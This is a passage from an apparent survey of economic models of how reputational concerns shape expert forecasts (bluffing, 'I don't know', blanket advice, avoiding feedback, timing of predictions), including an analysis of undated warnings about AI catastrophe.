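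In about 65% of cases, only the expert's claim fits the judge's estimate, so the judge picks the expert. In the other 35%, both claims fit, and the judge has to guess and is wrong half the time. The quack therefore wins about 17% of the time overall.

Quacks will imitate true answers only if the judge favours extreme claims when both speakers' claims pass the judge's check. A quack who says 50 will pass 40% of the time, but one who says 100 will pass only 20% of the time, because fewer of the judge's possible estimates lie close to the end of the scale. If the judge tossed a coin whenever both claims passed, quacks would therefore stick to moderate numbers. Instead, when both claims pass, the judge has to pick a quack who says 100 about 87% of the time and one who says 50 only about 43% of the time. Either claim then gives the quack the same 17% chance of winning. Favouring extreme claims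 doesn't make the judge less likely to pick the expert, because both speakers are equally likely to be the expert when both claims pass.

Hörner and Onuchic prove that the expert does not gain by exaggerating too, because the advantage given to extreme claims never makes up for the greater risk of failing the check. An expert who knows that the answer is 80 will always pass the check by saying 80, but would fail it half the time by saying 100. The quack doesn't know the answer, so exaggerating carries no comparable risk.

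This model differs from ordinary reputational cheap talk because the judge is free to choose between equally credible speakers. In ordinary models, an expert's payoff follows automatically from what the audience believes, which leaves no room to reward an extreme claim over an equally credible moderate one. Hörner and Onuchic note that truth-telling would also fail in this model if payoffs worked that way.

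The expert stays honest under several changes to the model, but the quack often becomes more cautious. If extreme answers are rare enough, quacks stop giving them. A quack whom the judge already favours also avoids extreme answers. At odds of 60 to 40, the favoured quack in the example would stay between about 17 and 83, while the less favoured one would still use the whole scale. But when the judge chooses between a single speaker and a fixed alternative, quacks sometimes lean towards extreme claims, because an extreme claim that fits the judge's estimate is stronger evidence of expertise.

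The truth-telling result still holds if the quack has a blurred version of the expert's information. A more serious limit is that the proof does not cover two speakers with separate, imperfect evidence about the world, which is the usual situation when forecasters disagree about a distant event.

The speakers in this model must answer. Letting them stay silent could leave the truthful equilibrium unchanged, because the expert always has an answer and the judge could take silence as an admission of being a quack. A quack who stayed silent would then lose the 17% chance of winning by guessing.

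Letting the judge refuse both speakers would change much more. The judge could ask each speaker whether they are the expert and reject both if both say yes. A quack would then gain nothing by lying, and the judge could identify the expert every time. This requires the judge to know that exactly one speaker is an expert. If their expertise were independent, both claims could be true.

Judges who know more also choose better. A judge whose estimate was always within 10 of the truth would pick the expert 91% of the time, compared with 83% for a margin of 20 and 71% for 40. Hörner and Onuchic connect this to a 2024 experiment by Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat, who asked people to tell true news stories from false ones. Differences in participants' socioeconomic background mattered up to about ten times as much as whether a story suited their politics. But background is only a rough stand-in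 for prior knowledge, so the experiment is consistent with the model but doesn't test its mechanism.

### What audiences reward

These models assume that audiences draw correct conclusions from what they hear, but real listeners may simply like precise answers. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) showed people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the correct answer was 159. About 90% preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the answer.

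The result shows that people will accept some error in exchange for a more informative answer, but it is weaker evidence that they reward false precision. The middle of the narrow range, 145, is slightly closer to 159 than the middle of the wide range, 175, so participants may have been rewarding the better guess. The wide range, 50 to 300, is also almost useless. And someone can prefer an estimate without concluding, as a reputational model requires, that the person who gave it is more skilled.

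Yaniv and Foster explain the preference as a trade-off between informativeness and accuracy. They measure accuracy by dividing the error by the width of the range, so the same error counts as worse when the range is narrow. If the true value is 159, the midpoint of "120–140" is off by about one and a half times the range's width, and the midpoint of "130–132" by about 14 times. On this account, precision helps a forecaster only up to a point, at least once the truth is known. But listeners can see immediately how precise a forecast is, while they may wait years to learn whether it was accurate. Yaniv and Foster suggest that this difference in timing encourages people to give narrow estimates.

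People do give very narrow ranges. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 students for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, only 43% of the ranges did. These ranges were not significantly wider than those of other students, who were told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. A typical student would have had to make the ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. The students had no professional reputation to protect, so the narrowness may reflect a habit of trying to be helpful, or overconfidence. Wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors, so a listener could use the width as a rough guide to the size of the likely error, but not as a limit on it.

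The table sets out what the models predict under different conditions.

| Condition | Predicted forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do not know their own ability, and the audience allows for their incentives | Coarse: the direction of the evidence at most | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| Experts do not know their own ability, and the audience takes forecasts at face value | Shaded towards the public expectation | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
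| The audience commits to judging only the size of errors | Honest | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| The closest of many forecasts wins a prize | Extreme, but the audience can work out the signal | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| Forecasters care about both the prize and their reputation | Extreme, then honest, shaded and finally coarse as reputation matters more | Marinovic and colleagues |
| Experts know their own ability, and the public expectation is firm | Extreme | Marinovic and colleagues |
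| Experts know their own ability, and the public expectation is weak | Shaded towards the public expectation | Marinovic and colleagues |
| A judge with some knowledge must choose between an expert and a quack | Honest from the expert; imitation from the quack, often leaning towards moderate claims | Hörner and Onuchic |

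## When experts will admit that they do not know

In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the expert always knows the answer, so a judge can take silence as a sign that the speaker is a quack. On many real questions, even the best specialists don't know the answer, and an audience that hears "I don't know" has to work out whether the expert is incompetent or the question is too hard. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) model experts who would rather bluff than leave their competence in doubt, and ask what an audience could check to stop the bluffing.

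### Two reasons for having no answer

Their example is a regulator who must decide how strictly to limit a chemical and asks an expert whether it is harmful. The question is *answerable* if existing research settles it. A skilled expert can read the research and learns either the answer or that nobody has one. An unskilled expert learns neither. Experts know whether they are skilled and, in the first version of the model, care only about their reputation.

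Suppose that 80 experts each face one question, that half of them are skilled, that research settles a quarter of such questions, and that 60% of such chemicals are harmful. Of the 40 skilled experts, 10 will know the answer and 30 will know that nobody does. If everyone is honest, those 30 and the 40 unskilled experts all say "I don't know", so admitting ignorance lowers an expert's reputation from 0.50 to 30/70, or about 0.43. A definite answer raises it to 1, because only skilled experts have answers. If the regulator never checks the answers, all 70 would rather claim to know.

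Such claims lead to bad decisions. Backus and Little score a decision as 1 − (a − x)², where a is the strictness of the rule, from 0 to 1, and x is 1 if the chemical is harmful and 0 if it is not. The best strictness equals the probability that the chemical is harmful. If that probability is 0.6 and nobody knows the answer, a strictness of 0.6 scores 0.76 on average, while a regulator who believes a bluff and imposes a total ban averages 0.60. A regulator who expects bluffs will also discount the answers of experts who do know.

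### Why checking the outcome does not stop the guessing

One remedy is *outcome validation*, which Backus and Little call state validation. The regulator waits to learn whether the chemical is harmful and compares that with what the expert said. An expert who has no answer and guesses "harmful" will be right 60% of the time, which raises the expert's reputation to 1. If the guess is wrong, the regulator learns only that the expert did not know. A skilled expert facing an unanswerable question knows as little about the chemical as an unskilled one and has the same reasons to guess, so the regulator cannot tell from the error which of the two it hired. The expert's reputation falls to 0.43, the same as after admitting ignorance.

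Say "I don't know": 0.43

Guess "harmful": 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.43 ≈ 0.77

Guessing is never worse for an expert than admitting ignorance and can be better, so every expert without an answer guesses. In equilibrium, these experts say "harmful" 63% of the time and "harmless" 37% of the time. Because the regulator expects this, hearing "harmful" raises its estimate only from 60% to 65%, and hearing "harmless" lowers it only to 52%. The check still helps, because without it the answers would contain no information.

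The argument depends on Backus and Little's assumption that experts with identical incentives behave identically, and that the audience reasons accordingly even when it sees something unexpected. They call the result a Markov sequential equilibrium. Without this assumption, the regulator could treat any wrong guess as proof of incompetence. In the example, experts would still guess, because guessing would be worth 0.60 and an admission 0.43. But if 80% of experts were skilled, an admission would be worth 0.75, and experts could honestly admit that they do not know. The assumption suits an audience that thinks carefully about why experts err. A public that resents false confidence might punish errors more harshly and get more honest experts.

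### Checking whether the question had an answer

When a question is unanswerable, a skilled expert can guess the outcome no better than an unskilled one, but knows that the question is unanswerable. Backus and Little therefore propose *difficulty validation*, in which the regulator later learns whether the research could have settled the question.

Suppose again that the regulator expects honesty. If the question turns out to have been unanswerable, an expert who said "I don't know" keeps a reputation of 0.50, because every honest expert would have said the same. If it was answerable, that expert's reputation falls to 0, because a skilled expert would have known the answer. The reputation of an expert who gave a definite answer to an unanswerable question also falls to 0, because a skilled expert would have recognized that it was unanswerable and said "I don't know".

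A skilled expert with no answer can therefore expect 0.50 from admitting it and 0 from bluffing. An unskilled expert does not know which kind of question this is, and compares

Say "I don't know": 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 0.38

Bluff: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

Both kinds of expert are honest. If g is the share of skilled experts and e the share of answerable questions, unskilled experts will be honest as long as

(1 − e)g ≥ e, which means e ≤ g/(1 + g).

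Here the limit is one third. If the regulator also checks the outcome, a bluffer has to guess correctly, and the limit rises to 45%.

When difficulty validation is the only check, an expert who knows that the chemical is harmful would earn the same reputation by calling it harmless, since the regulator checks only whether the question could be answered. The expert has a reason to tell the truth if they care even very slightly about the regulator's decision, or if the regulator also checks whether the chemical turned out to be harmful.

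Above the limit, unskilled experts start to bluff. The table shows what happens in the example as more questions become answerable, assuming experts care slightly about the decision.

| Share of questions that are answerable | Skilled experts who say "I don't know" | Unskilled experts who say it | Chance that someone who says it is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 100% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
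| 60% | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Saying "I don't know" is weak evidence against an expert in a field where most questions have no answer, but it is evidence of skill where most questions do, because unskilled experts no longer dare to say it. Having more answerable questions can also make decisions worse. As the answerable share rises from 33% to 50%, the advice loses a quarter of its value to the regulator, because the harm from more bluffing outweighs the benefit of more knowledge.

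### Experts who care about the decision

An expert may also want the regulator to decide well. When the regulator expects honesty, bluffing "harmful" lowers average decision quality by 0.16, from 0.76 to 0.60. With no check, the bluff improves the expert's reputation by 0.57, so an expert will be honest only if decision quality matters to them at least 0.57/0.16, or about 3.6, times as much as reputation. An outcome check reduces this threshold to 2.1. With a difficulty check, even the slightest concern for decision quality is enough to keep the expert in the example honest.

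Backus and Little think experts' concern for the decision is usually weak, because a policy seldom affects an expert's own life as much as losing a job would. Their argument is therefore about experts with little personal stake in the outcome.

A difficulty check can also backfire. *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (Backus and Little, 2020) derives formulas that show this for a field where 90% of experts are skilled and 75% of questions are answerable. Honesty there requires a weight on the decision of 1.9 with no check and 3.3 with a difficulty check. Most experts who lack an answer in such a field are skilled, so admitting it does little harm to an expert's reputation if nobody checks whether the question was answerable. With the check, an unskilled expert who admits to not knowing the answer to an answerable question can no longer pass for a skilled one.

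### "I don't know", "nobody can know" and "nobody can know when"

An expert with no answer would rather say "nobody can know" than "I don't know", because the first is about the question and the second is about the expert. For that reason, "nobody can know" carries no extra weight on its own. Backus and Little show that no equilibrium can fully separate experts who lack an answer because the evidence is unclear from those who lack one because they are incompetent. If one did, the regulator would choose the same rule in either case, but blaming the evidence would earn a better reputation, so incompetent experts would blame it too. The claim becomes informative only if someone later checks whether the question could have been answered.

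Calling a question unanswerable is a statement about the evidence available now. In *I Don't Know*, an earlier working paper, Backus and Little (2018) point out that such a question may still have an answer. For example, a close election may be impossible to call in advance, but everyone later learns the result.

Some authors say of an AI catastrophe, "I know that it will happen but nobody can know when." The two claims are compatible, just as a physicist can know that an atom of carbon-14 will decay and that nobody can predict when. But each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that specialists cannot forecast the date supports "nobody can know when" but not "it will happen". An audience that respects people who admit their limits may still give the speaker credit for both claims.

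The physicist can also say that the atom has an even chance of decaying within about 5,700 years. Someone who cannot say when an event will happen can still give the probability that it will happen by each deadline. To justify leaving out the probabilities as well, the speaker would have to make the much stronger claim that nobody can know those either.

Either version can be tested. Researchers could ask specialists for dated probabilities on many related questions, such as when AI systems will reach particular milestones, and compare their answers with a simple baseline that assumes the same chance every year. If the specialists repeatedly beat the baseline, at least some of the timing would be knowable. If they didn't, the claim would gain some support, though the specialists might just be unskilled. Agreement among them would prove little, since it could be the result of herding.

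### Blanket and conditional advice

In Backus and Little's model, experts claim to know more than they do. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, studies experts who leave out useful detail. Suppose that a treatment is right for half of all patients, and that an expert can say either "take it" or "take it only if you have this symptom". The blanket advice is right 50% of the time whoever gives it. The conditional advice is right 90% of the time if the expert is skilled and 50% of the time otherwise, because only skilled experts pick a symptom that matters. Suppose also that a quarter of experts are skilled, and that no expert knows whether they are.

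Conditional advice is then right 60% of the time on average. The expert's reputation rises from 0.25 to 0.375 if the advice works and drops to about 0.06 if it fails. Blanket advice leaves the reputation at 0.25 whatever happens. The patient cannot blame the expert for leaving out the symptom, because the patient does not know which symptoms might have mattered.

As with Holmström's managers, the choice depends on how rewards change with reputation. An expert whose rewards rise more slowly as reputation grows may omit the condition. In Davies's example, the reward is w times the square root of reputation, and a correct decision is worth 1 to the expert. Including the condition raises accuracy by 0.10 but lowers the expected reward by about 0.033w, so the expert includes it only if w is below about 3.07.

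Experts are even more cautious when their job is at stake. If an expert keeps their job only when their reputation stays at 0.25 or above, blanket advice keeps the job safe, while conditional advice puts it at risk 40% of the time. The expert will then give conditional advice only if the job is worth at most a quarter as much as a correct decision. Davies suggests removing the risk by keeping the expert on even after a failure or by making clear that the work is a one-off.

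*Endogenous Vindication* (2025) shows that making it easier for experts to put effort into their advice can stop them from giving advice at all, because a failure then does more damage to their reputation. The proof establishes that this is possible when experts dislike risk and care about their careers, but not how often it happens. Experts can also have a motive for blanket advice that is unrelated to skill. In *A Theory of One-Size-Fits-All Recommendations*, Levit and Tsoy (2022) find that giving two people the same recommendation can increase an expert's influence by hiding a conflict of interest.

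Davies's result holds only if giving blanket advice does the expert no harm, but listeners may think less of an expert who gives it. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* reports experiments in which young children judged that a speaker who called an unfamiliar thing a bird knew less than one who also described its beak. If adults make the same inference about experts, leaving out the condition also hurts an expert's reputation.

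A hedge may therefore be a sign of skill or of evasion, depending partly on how easily the expert could still be proved wrong. "Take it only if you have this symptom" covers every patient, and can prove wrong for those with the symptom and for those without it. A warning that applies only if AI development continues at its present pace goes untested if development slows. A condition that makes advice easier to test suggests that the expert is willing to be tested, but it is not proof of skill. Davies shows that if only skilled experts gave conditional advice, unskilled ones would copy them.

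### How far the assumptions hold

Backus and Little also analyse a version in which skill and difficulty vary continuously, as they do in reality, and an expert can answer a question if their skill is high enough for its difficulty. Honesty is still possible when the regulator checks both the outcome and the difficulty, but only if some questions are too hard for everyone. With a 60% prior, at least 29% of questions must be that hard. If the best experts could sometimes answer the hardest questions, a confident answer to one would suggest great skill, and checking difficulty alone would no longer deter bluffing.

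The assumption that experts know their own skill matters more. Without it, an expert who finds no answer cannot tell whether the cause is a lack of skill or an unanswerable question. Skilled and unskilled experts who face an unanswerable question then have no reason to act differently, so a bluff leaves their reputation at 0.50. In the original example, 60 of the 70 experts with no answer have an unanswerable question. Bluffing would be worth 10/70 × 1 + 60/70 × 0.50, or about 0.57, compared with 0.43 for an admission, so experts would bluff despite the difficulty check. Ottaviani and Sørensen's coarse forecasts come from experts who do not know how good they are, so Backus and Little's remedy would not help there.

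The remedy also works only if the audience can find out whether a question was answerable. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, asked 53 adults and about twice as many children to choose the better of two experts. The first gave an exact number, and the second said that a precise answer was impossible. When the exact number was unknowable, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone National Park, adults chose the second expert 90% of the time. Children in kindergarten and first grade did so less than 30% of the time. In a second experiment, children aged five to eight could tell which facts would be hard to find out, but still tended to prefer the exact answer.

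The adults' result is encouraging, but the experts who declined to answer said "nobody can know", so the result does not show how adults treat a bare "I don't know". *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* adds that a forced choice cannot show whether people trust the hesitant expert or merely distrust the overconfident one. It was also unusually easy to judge whether the answers could be known. Anyone can see that nobody has counted the leaves in Yellowstone, but a regulator may need an expert to say whether research has settled the effects of a chemical.

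*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) suggests questions that a non-specialist can ask any expert, such as what would change the number and what the expert left out of the analysis. These may expose a careless expert, but a fluent bluffer can answer them. Backus and Little would bring in other specialists and ask some of them only whether the evidence is solid. They also suggest paying a flat fee to an expert the regulator is unlikely to hire again, because that person has less reason to pretend to know.

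## Undated forecasts and the choice of whether to be checked

In Backus and Little's model, a regulator chooses what to check, but experts can often influence what gets checked. If an analyst talks investors out of funding a start-up, nobody will learn whether it would have made money. Similarly, if a referee persuades a journal to reject a paper, few people will read it and discover that it was good. An undated forecast also protects the forecaster, because it has no deadline after which listeners can say it was wrong.

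Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the audience sees the outcome whatever the expert says. Without that assumption, an expert has to consider both what a message reveals about their signal and whether it will lead to a test.

### Advice that prevents its own test

Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, study an expert who receives a "yes" or "no" signal about whether a project is good and does not know their own ability. After hearing the expert, each audience member decides whether to try the project. The more people try it, the more accurately everyone learns whether it was good, and the audience then judges the expert by this feedback.

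In the simplest version, the audience learns the truth if its estimate after the report reaches some threshold, and otherwise learns nothing. Suppose that everyone gives a start-up a 40% chance of success and that investors will fund anything with at least an even chance. As before, half of all experts are skilled and right 80% of the time, and the rest are right 60% of the time. An expert with a "yes" signal thinks the start-up has a 61% chance. If investors expect honesty, "yes" will lead them to fund it and "no" will lower their estimate to 22%, so that they stay away. The expert can then expect:

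Say "yes" (investors will see the result): 0.61 × 0.57 + 0.39 × 0.33 ≈ 0.48

Say "no" (investors will never see it): 0.52

The second figure is above 0.50 because the start-up is more likely to fail than to succeed, so skilled experts receive "no" signals slightly more often than unskilled ones. The expert therefore advises against a start-up they believe will probably succeed. If investors learned the outcome whatever the expert said, saying "no" would be worth only 0.43, and the expert would be honest.

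With guaranteed feedback, experts in this example can be honest at any prior from 30% to 70%. If feedback follows only a favourable report, the range shrinks to between 50% and 70%. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because a newcomer with a 40% chance of success cannot get the honest assessment available to an established firm with a 60% chance. If even a favourable report would not persuade anyone to try the project, there is no feedback, and experts can be honest only at a prior of exactly 50%.

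### Why a better reputation can make an expert less credible

Suppose the investors are bolder and will fund anything with at least a 25% chance of success. A "no" from an expert with a reputation of 0.50 lowers their estimate to 22%, so it still prevents a test and the expert still has a reason to lie. An expert with a reputation of 0.25 is right only 65% of the time on average, so a "no" lowers the estimate only to 26% and the investors go ahead. The investors will see the result whatever this expert says, so this expert can be honest, unlike the more reputable one.

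Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. In the simple version of their model, it arises only when the prior is below 50% and the audience would act on a probability below 50%. A similar problem appears if feedback is always somewhat noisy. As the expert's expected ability approaches perfection, the range of priors that allows honesty shrinks towards 50%, because an audience that trusts the expert almost completely will assume that any feedback contradicting the forecast is wrong.

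A second expert can help. If two experts with reputations of 0.50 advise the bolder investors at the same time, one "yes" is enough to get the start-up funded, because conflicting reports leave the estimate at 40%. An expert who has a "yes" signal and an honest rival can now expect a reputation of 0.48 from saying "yes" and 0.46 from saying "no". But competition does harm if one unfavourable report would not prevent the test and two would. Skilled experts who know their own ability are honest at every prior in the most informative equilibrium, as they are with guaranteed feedback.

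In *Structural Estimation of Expert Strategic Bias*, Camara and Dupuis (2014) looked for these effects in reviews of films released in the United States between 2004 and 2013. They used reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that classes each one as positive or negative. Because they could not observe reviewers' private opinions, they estimated each reviewer's ability from films with balanced expectations, for which the theory predicts honest reviews. They then used these estimates to simulate honest reviews of other films.

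When expectations for a film were low, reviewers turned a favourable private opinion into a bad review an estimated 8 to 11% of the time. When expectations were high, they hid an unfavourable opinion 13 to 15% of the time. Better-known reviewers, as measured by Google searches, behaved slightly differently from others in the way the guru effect predicts.

These estimates are stronger evidence that reviewers lean towards the prior than that they avoid feedback. If reviewers wanted to avoid feedback, that should add to the bias against films with poor prospects, yet the estimated bias is larger for films with good ones. This comparison is not decisive, because expectations may have been more lopsided for one group than for the other. The data also can't distinguish reviewers whose sincere opinions follow the hype from those who conceal their opinions.

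### Safe advice in other settings

Other economists have found similar problems in settings where an expert's advice affects the evidence about the expert. Mariano's *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* models a credit rating agency that reports what it knows when its information is precise. If the information is noisy and the agency has no competitors, it may ignore it and repeat what the public already believes. *Learning about analysts* (Rüdiger and Vigier, 2019) considers stock analysts, whose recommendations move the prices that investors later use to judge them. An incompetent analyst with a good enough reputation can avoid being found out for a while, and under some conditions forever.

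Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, ask how sure an expert must be before recommending a risky option, such as a new medical procedure, when safe advice leaves reputation unchanged. If there is no bonus for success, the expert recommends the risky option when the probability of success is at least

loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure),

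where the gain and loss are changes in the value of the expert's reputation. With the accuracies used above and rewards that rise in proportion to reputation, an expert whose reputation is 0.50 gains 0.07 or loses 0.17, and so must be about 70% sure. The figure is 62% for an expert with a reputation of 0.10 and 78% for one with a reputation of 0.90, which fits the common impression that senior experts play safe.

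Lukyanov and Vlasova attribute senior experts' caution partly to organizations following their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible. But it also makes their successes more visible, and the chance that the organization follows the advice cancels out of the formula. Their caution instead depends on whether the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success as reputation rises. Where it doesn't, senior experts may take more risks than junior ones.

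*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that an organization can encourage risky advice more cheaply by protecting advisers after a failure than by paying them for success. Suppose that an organization wants advisers to recommend any project they are at least 50% sure will succeed, and that those who recommend one are 75% sure on average. A bonus of 2 for success and a payment of 2 after failure are each worth 1 to an adviser who is 50% sure. On average, the bonus costs the organization 1.5 per recommendation and the failure payment costs 0.5, because most of the bonus goes to confident advisers who needed no encouragement. The payment need not be cash; Davies's remedy of keeping the adviser on would also work. The case for protecting advisers weakens if they know their own ability, since they may then recommend too many risky projects instead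 of too few.

### An unchecked warning at a 10% prior

Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that safe advice leaves an expert's reputation unchanged. This suits a question on which opinion is evenly divided, but when one answer is much more likely than the other, an audience can learn about the expert from the message alone.

Suppose an expert receives a "yes" signal about an AI catastrophe that everyone else gives a 10% chance, and the audience expects honesty but will never compare the report with the outcome. An unchecked "yes" leaves the expert with a reputation of 0.38, because unskilled experts raise more false alarms. Of 500 skilled experts, 370 would receive a "no" signal, as would 290 of 500 unskilled ones, so an unchecked "no" gives a reputation of 370/660, or 0.56. The table compares these figures with the reputation the same expert can expect if the audience will see the outcome.

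| Message from an expert with a "yes" signal | Expected reputation if the audience sees the outcome | Reputation if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "No" | 0.52 | 0.56 |

An honest warning earns an average reputation of 0.38 with or without a check, because the possible results of the check average out to the reputation that the warning alone produces. But an expert who hides the warning by saying "no" benefits from avoiding the check, because nobody will find out that the answer was wrong. Without a check, the advantage of saying "no" grows from 0.14 to 0.18.

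An expert who knows they are weaker than their reputation has more to gain from avoiding a check. After a "yes" signal, an unskilled expert who knows their own ability puts the risk at 14% and can expect a checked warning to be worth 0.37. A skilled one puts the risk at 31% and can expect 0.41. An unchecked warning is worth 0.38 to either, so the unskilled expert gains by leaving out the date and the skilled expert loses. These figures assume that the audience draws no conclusion from the missing date. The difference is small for one forecast, but an unskilled expert who accepts many checks will eventually lose their reputation.

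Avoiding a check also helps an expert who dislikes risk to their standing, like Davies's experts who could lose their jobs. But if a client hired only advisers with reputations above 0.55, the expert would want the check, because they would have a 21% chance of getting the job with it and no chance without it. Similarly, in the basic model of *Endogenous Vindication*, experts never withhold useful advice to avoid evaluation if their rewards rise in proportion to reputation or faster.

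An expert gains most from avoiding a check when the audience does not discount unchecked claims. A less careful audience might leave the expert's reputation at 0.50 until something proves the warning wrong. An undated warning would then leave the expert's reputation unchanged, while a dated one would lower their expected reputation to 0.38. Such an audience is plausible, since the evaluators in Meloso and colleagues' experiment were poor at working out how reporters behaved. The expert would be benefiting from the audience's mistake, which cannot happen in any of the models with fully rational audiences.

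### When to make a prediction

Experts can also choose when to speak. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) starts with an example that has two periods and two equally likely outcomes. A skilled forecaster may learn the outcome in the first period, in the second or not at all. An unskilled forecaster learns nothing. Forecasters know which kind they are, and each can make one prediction or stay silent. Everyone sees the outcome at the end of the second period. Forecasters receive a reward for their reputation at the end of each period, so they care how they look both before and after the audience learns the outcome.

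Smirnov and Starkov look for an equilibrium in which skilled forecasters immediately report what they learn and never guess. A wrong prediction then proves that the forecaster is unskilled. In each period, unskilled forecasters must sometimes predict and sometimes stay silent. If only skilled forecasters took one of these actions, taking it would prove skill, and unskilled forecasters would copy them.

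Let w be the reward for a given reputation. Write R for a forecaster's reputation just after an early prediction, S for the reputation after a silent first period, and C₁ and C₂ for the reputations after early and late predictions that prove correct. An unskilled forecaster has a 50% chance of guessing correctly and must be indifferent between guessing early and guessing late:

w(R) + ½w(C₁) = w(S) + ½w(C₂).

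A skilled forecaster who already knows the answer will certainly be right, and must not gain by waiting:

w(R) + w(C₁) ≥ w(S) + w(C₂).

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that C₁ must be at least as large as C₂, so a correct early prediction earns at least as good a reputation as a correct late one. The first line then requires R to be no larger than S, which means that until the outcome is known, predicting leaves a forecaster with a reputation no better than silence does. Since the possible reputations at the end of the first period must average to the original one, silence raises reputation or leaves it unchanged.

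The table gives the equilibrium when half of all forecasters are skilled, a skilled forecaster has a 50% chance of learning the answer in each period, and the reward is the square of the odds that the forecaster is skilled. These odds are the probability that the forecaster is skilled divided by the probability that they are not, so a reputation of 0.50 means odds of 1 and 0.75 means odds of 3.

| Choice | Reputation after the first period | Final reputation if right | Final reputation if wrong |
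|---|---|---|---|
| Predict in the first period | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Predict in the second period | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Stay silent | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Early predictions are right 74.4% of the time here, and late ones 73.7%. The gap is small, but it is in the direction predicted by the model, in which guessers make a larger share of the predictions as the event approaches.

Silence guarantees a final reputation of 0.56, while a late guess gives an even chance of 0.64 or zero. Unskilled forecasters accept the lower average only because the reward rises steeply at high reputations. If the final reward is strictly concave in the odds, meaning that each further rise in the odds adds less, no equilibrium of this kind has predictions at more than one date. This holds even when the reward is proportional to reputation expressed as a probability, because each further rise in the odds adds less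 to the probability.

Smirnov and Starkov argue that steep rewards are realistic where a few stars get most of the business, and they cite research showing that stock analysts with "All-Star" status earn more than otherwise similar colleagues. Their model also requires that neither outcome be too unlikely. With the squared reward and a prior of 10% for one outcome, the equilibrium is possible only if a skilled forecaster has at most about a 20% chance of learning the answer in each period. The model therefore suits some rare events, but only those that even skilled people learn about slowly.

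Extending the deadline for predictions makes the earlier ones at least as informative as they would have been under the shorter deadline. Forecasters have more reason to stay silent when their reputations have longer to grow, so fewer unskilled forecasters guess at any one time.

### What the timing of earnings forecasts shows

Stock analysts provide the best evidence, because they choose when to forecast a company's earnings and the company later publishes the actual figure. Smirnov and Starkov cite three studies, published in 2001 and 2014, that found that earlier forecasts were more informative. One of them, by Keskek, Tse and Tucker, also found that more competent analysts tend to forecast earlier.

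This is consistent with the model, but also with other explanations. The usual one is herding, in which forecasters prefer to repeat a forecast someone else has already made and share the blame if it is wrong. Keskek and colleagues attributed their result to analysts trying to publish before their rivals. Smirnov and Starkov show that neither herding nor competition is necessary, but not that they are absent. The timing studies do not measure whether analysts' reputations rise while they stay silent and fall when they publish, which would be a sharper test.

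Speaking first is not reliable evidence of skill either. A 2023 study found that about a sixth of brokers' reports came out after analysts on social media, who are probably less competent on average, had published. Ilan Guttman showed in 2010 that, in theory, more competent forecasters can speak later if they have more to learn by waiting.

The assumption that forecasters care how they look before the outcome is known has better support. Rees, Sharp and Twedt found in 2015 that media citations affected analysts' careers even after accounting for accuracy. This may reflect publicity more than a reputation for skill, but someone who forecasts a distant event may receive most of their rewards before the outcome is known.

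### Warnings that events can confirm but never refute

An undated warning can't be proved false on any particular day, and none of these models describes it exactly. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, everyone knows the date on which the outcome will appear, and a wrong prediction then ruins the forecaster. In Camara and Dupuis's, how much the audience learns depends on its own actions, but it learns at a fixed point, and what it learns can prove the expert right or wrong.

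Camara and Dupuis's model fits better if people act on the warning. If a warning leads governments to halt a project, nobody learns whether the project was dangerous, so the warning prevents feedback, like "no" in the start-up example. But if the public puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the model's experts are drawn towards calling the project safe. With the accuracies used above, the wish to avoid feedback produces false warnings only if the public already thinks a catastrophe more likely than not, so false warnings below that point would need another explanation.

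If nobody acts on the warning, a rational audience can still learn something from waiting. Suppose the audience initially sees a 10% chance that a catastrophe will ever happen. Suppose also that if one is coming, it has a 50% chance of arriving in the first 20 years and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of arriving in the next 20. If experts report honestly, a "yes" raises the audience's estimate to 21% and leaves the expert with a reputation of 0.38. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the estimate falls to 11% and the reputation to 0.36. After 40 years, the reputation is 0.35. It keeps falling towards 0.33, the reputation of an expert who was definitely wrong, but never reaches it. If the catastrophe happens, the reputation jumps to 0.57.

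Without a date, a mistaken expert therefore loses reputation slowly instead of suddenly, and loses 0.02 over a 20-year career instead of 0.05. The expert's average reputation is still 0.38 at every date, because the smaller loss comes with a smaller chance of being proved right during the career. As with the unchecked warning, leaving out the date benefits experts who know they are weak, fear a sharp fall or have an audience that forgets to lower its opinion as the years pass.

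This calculation assumes that forecasters report honestly, but the lack of a refutation would also affect who gives warnings. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, the threat of a ruined reputation discourages unskilled forecasters from guessing. Without that threat, more of them would probably issue warnings, and a rational audience would trust each undated warning less from the start.

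## Vague wording and the wish to persuade

An expert who doesn't care about reputation may still be vague in order to influence what the audience does. A safety campaigner may want stricter rules than the government would choose with the same information, and a company may want looser ones. A government that knows this will not take their exact claims at face value, so the campaigner and the company can communicate only in broad categories. These look much like the coarse messages of an expert protecting a reputation.

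### An adviser who wants stricter rules

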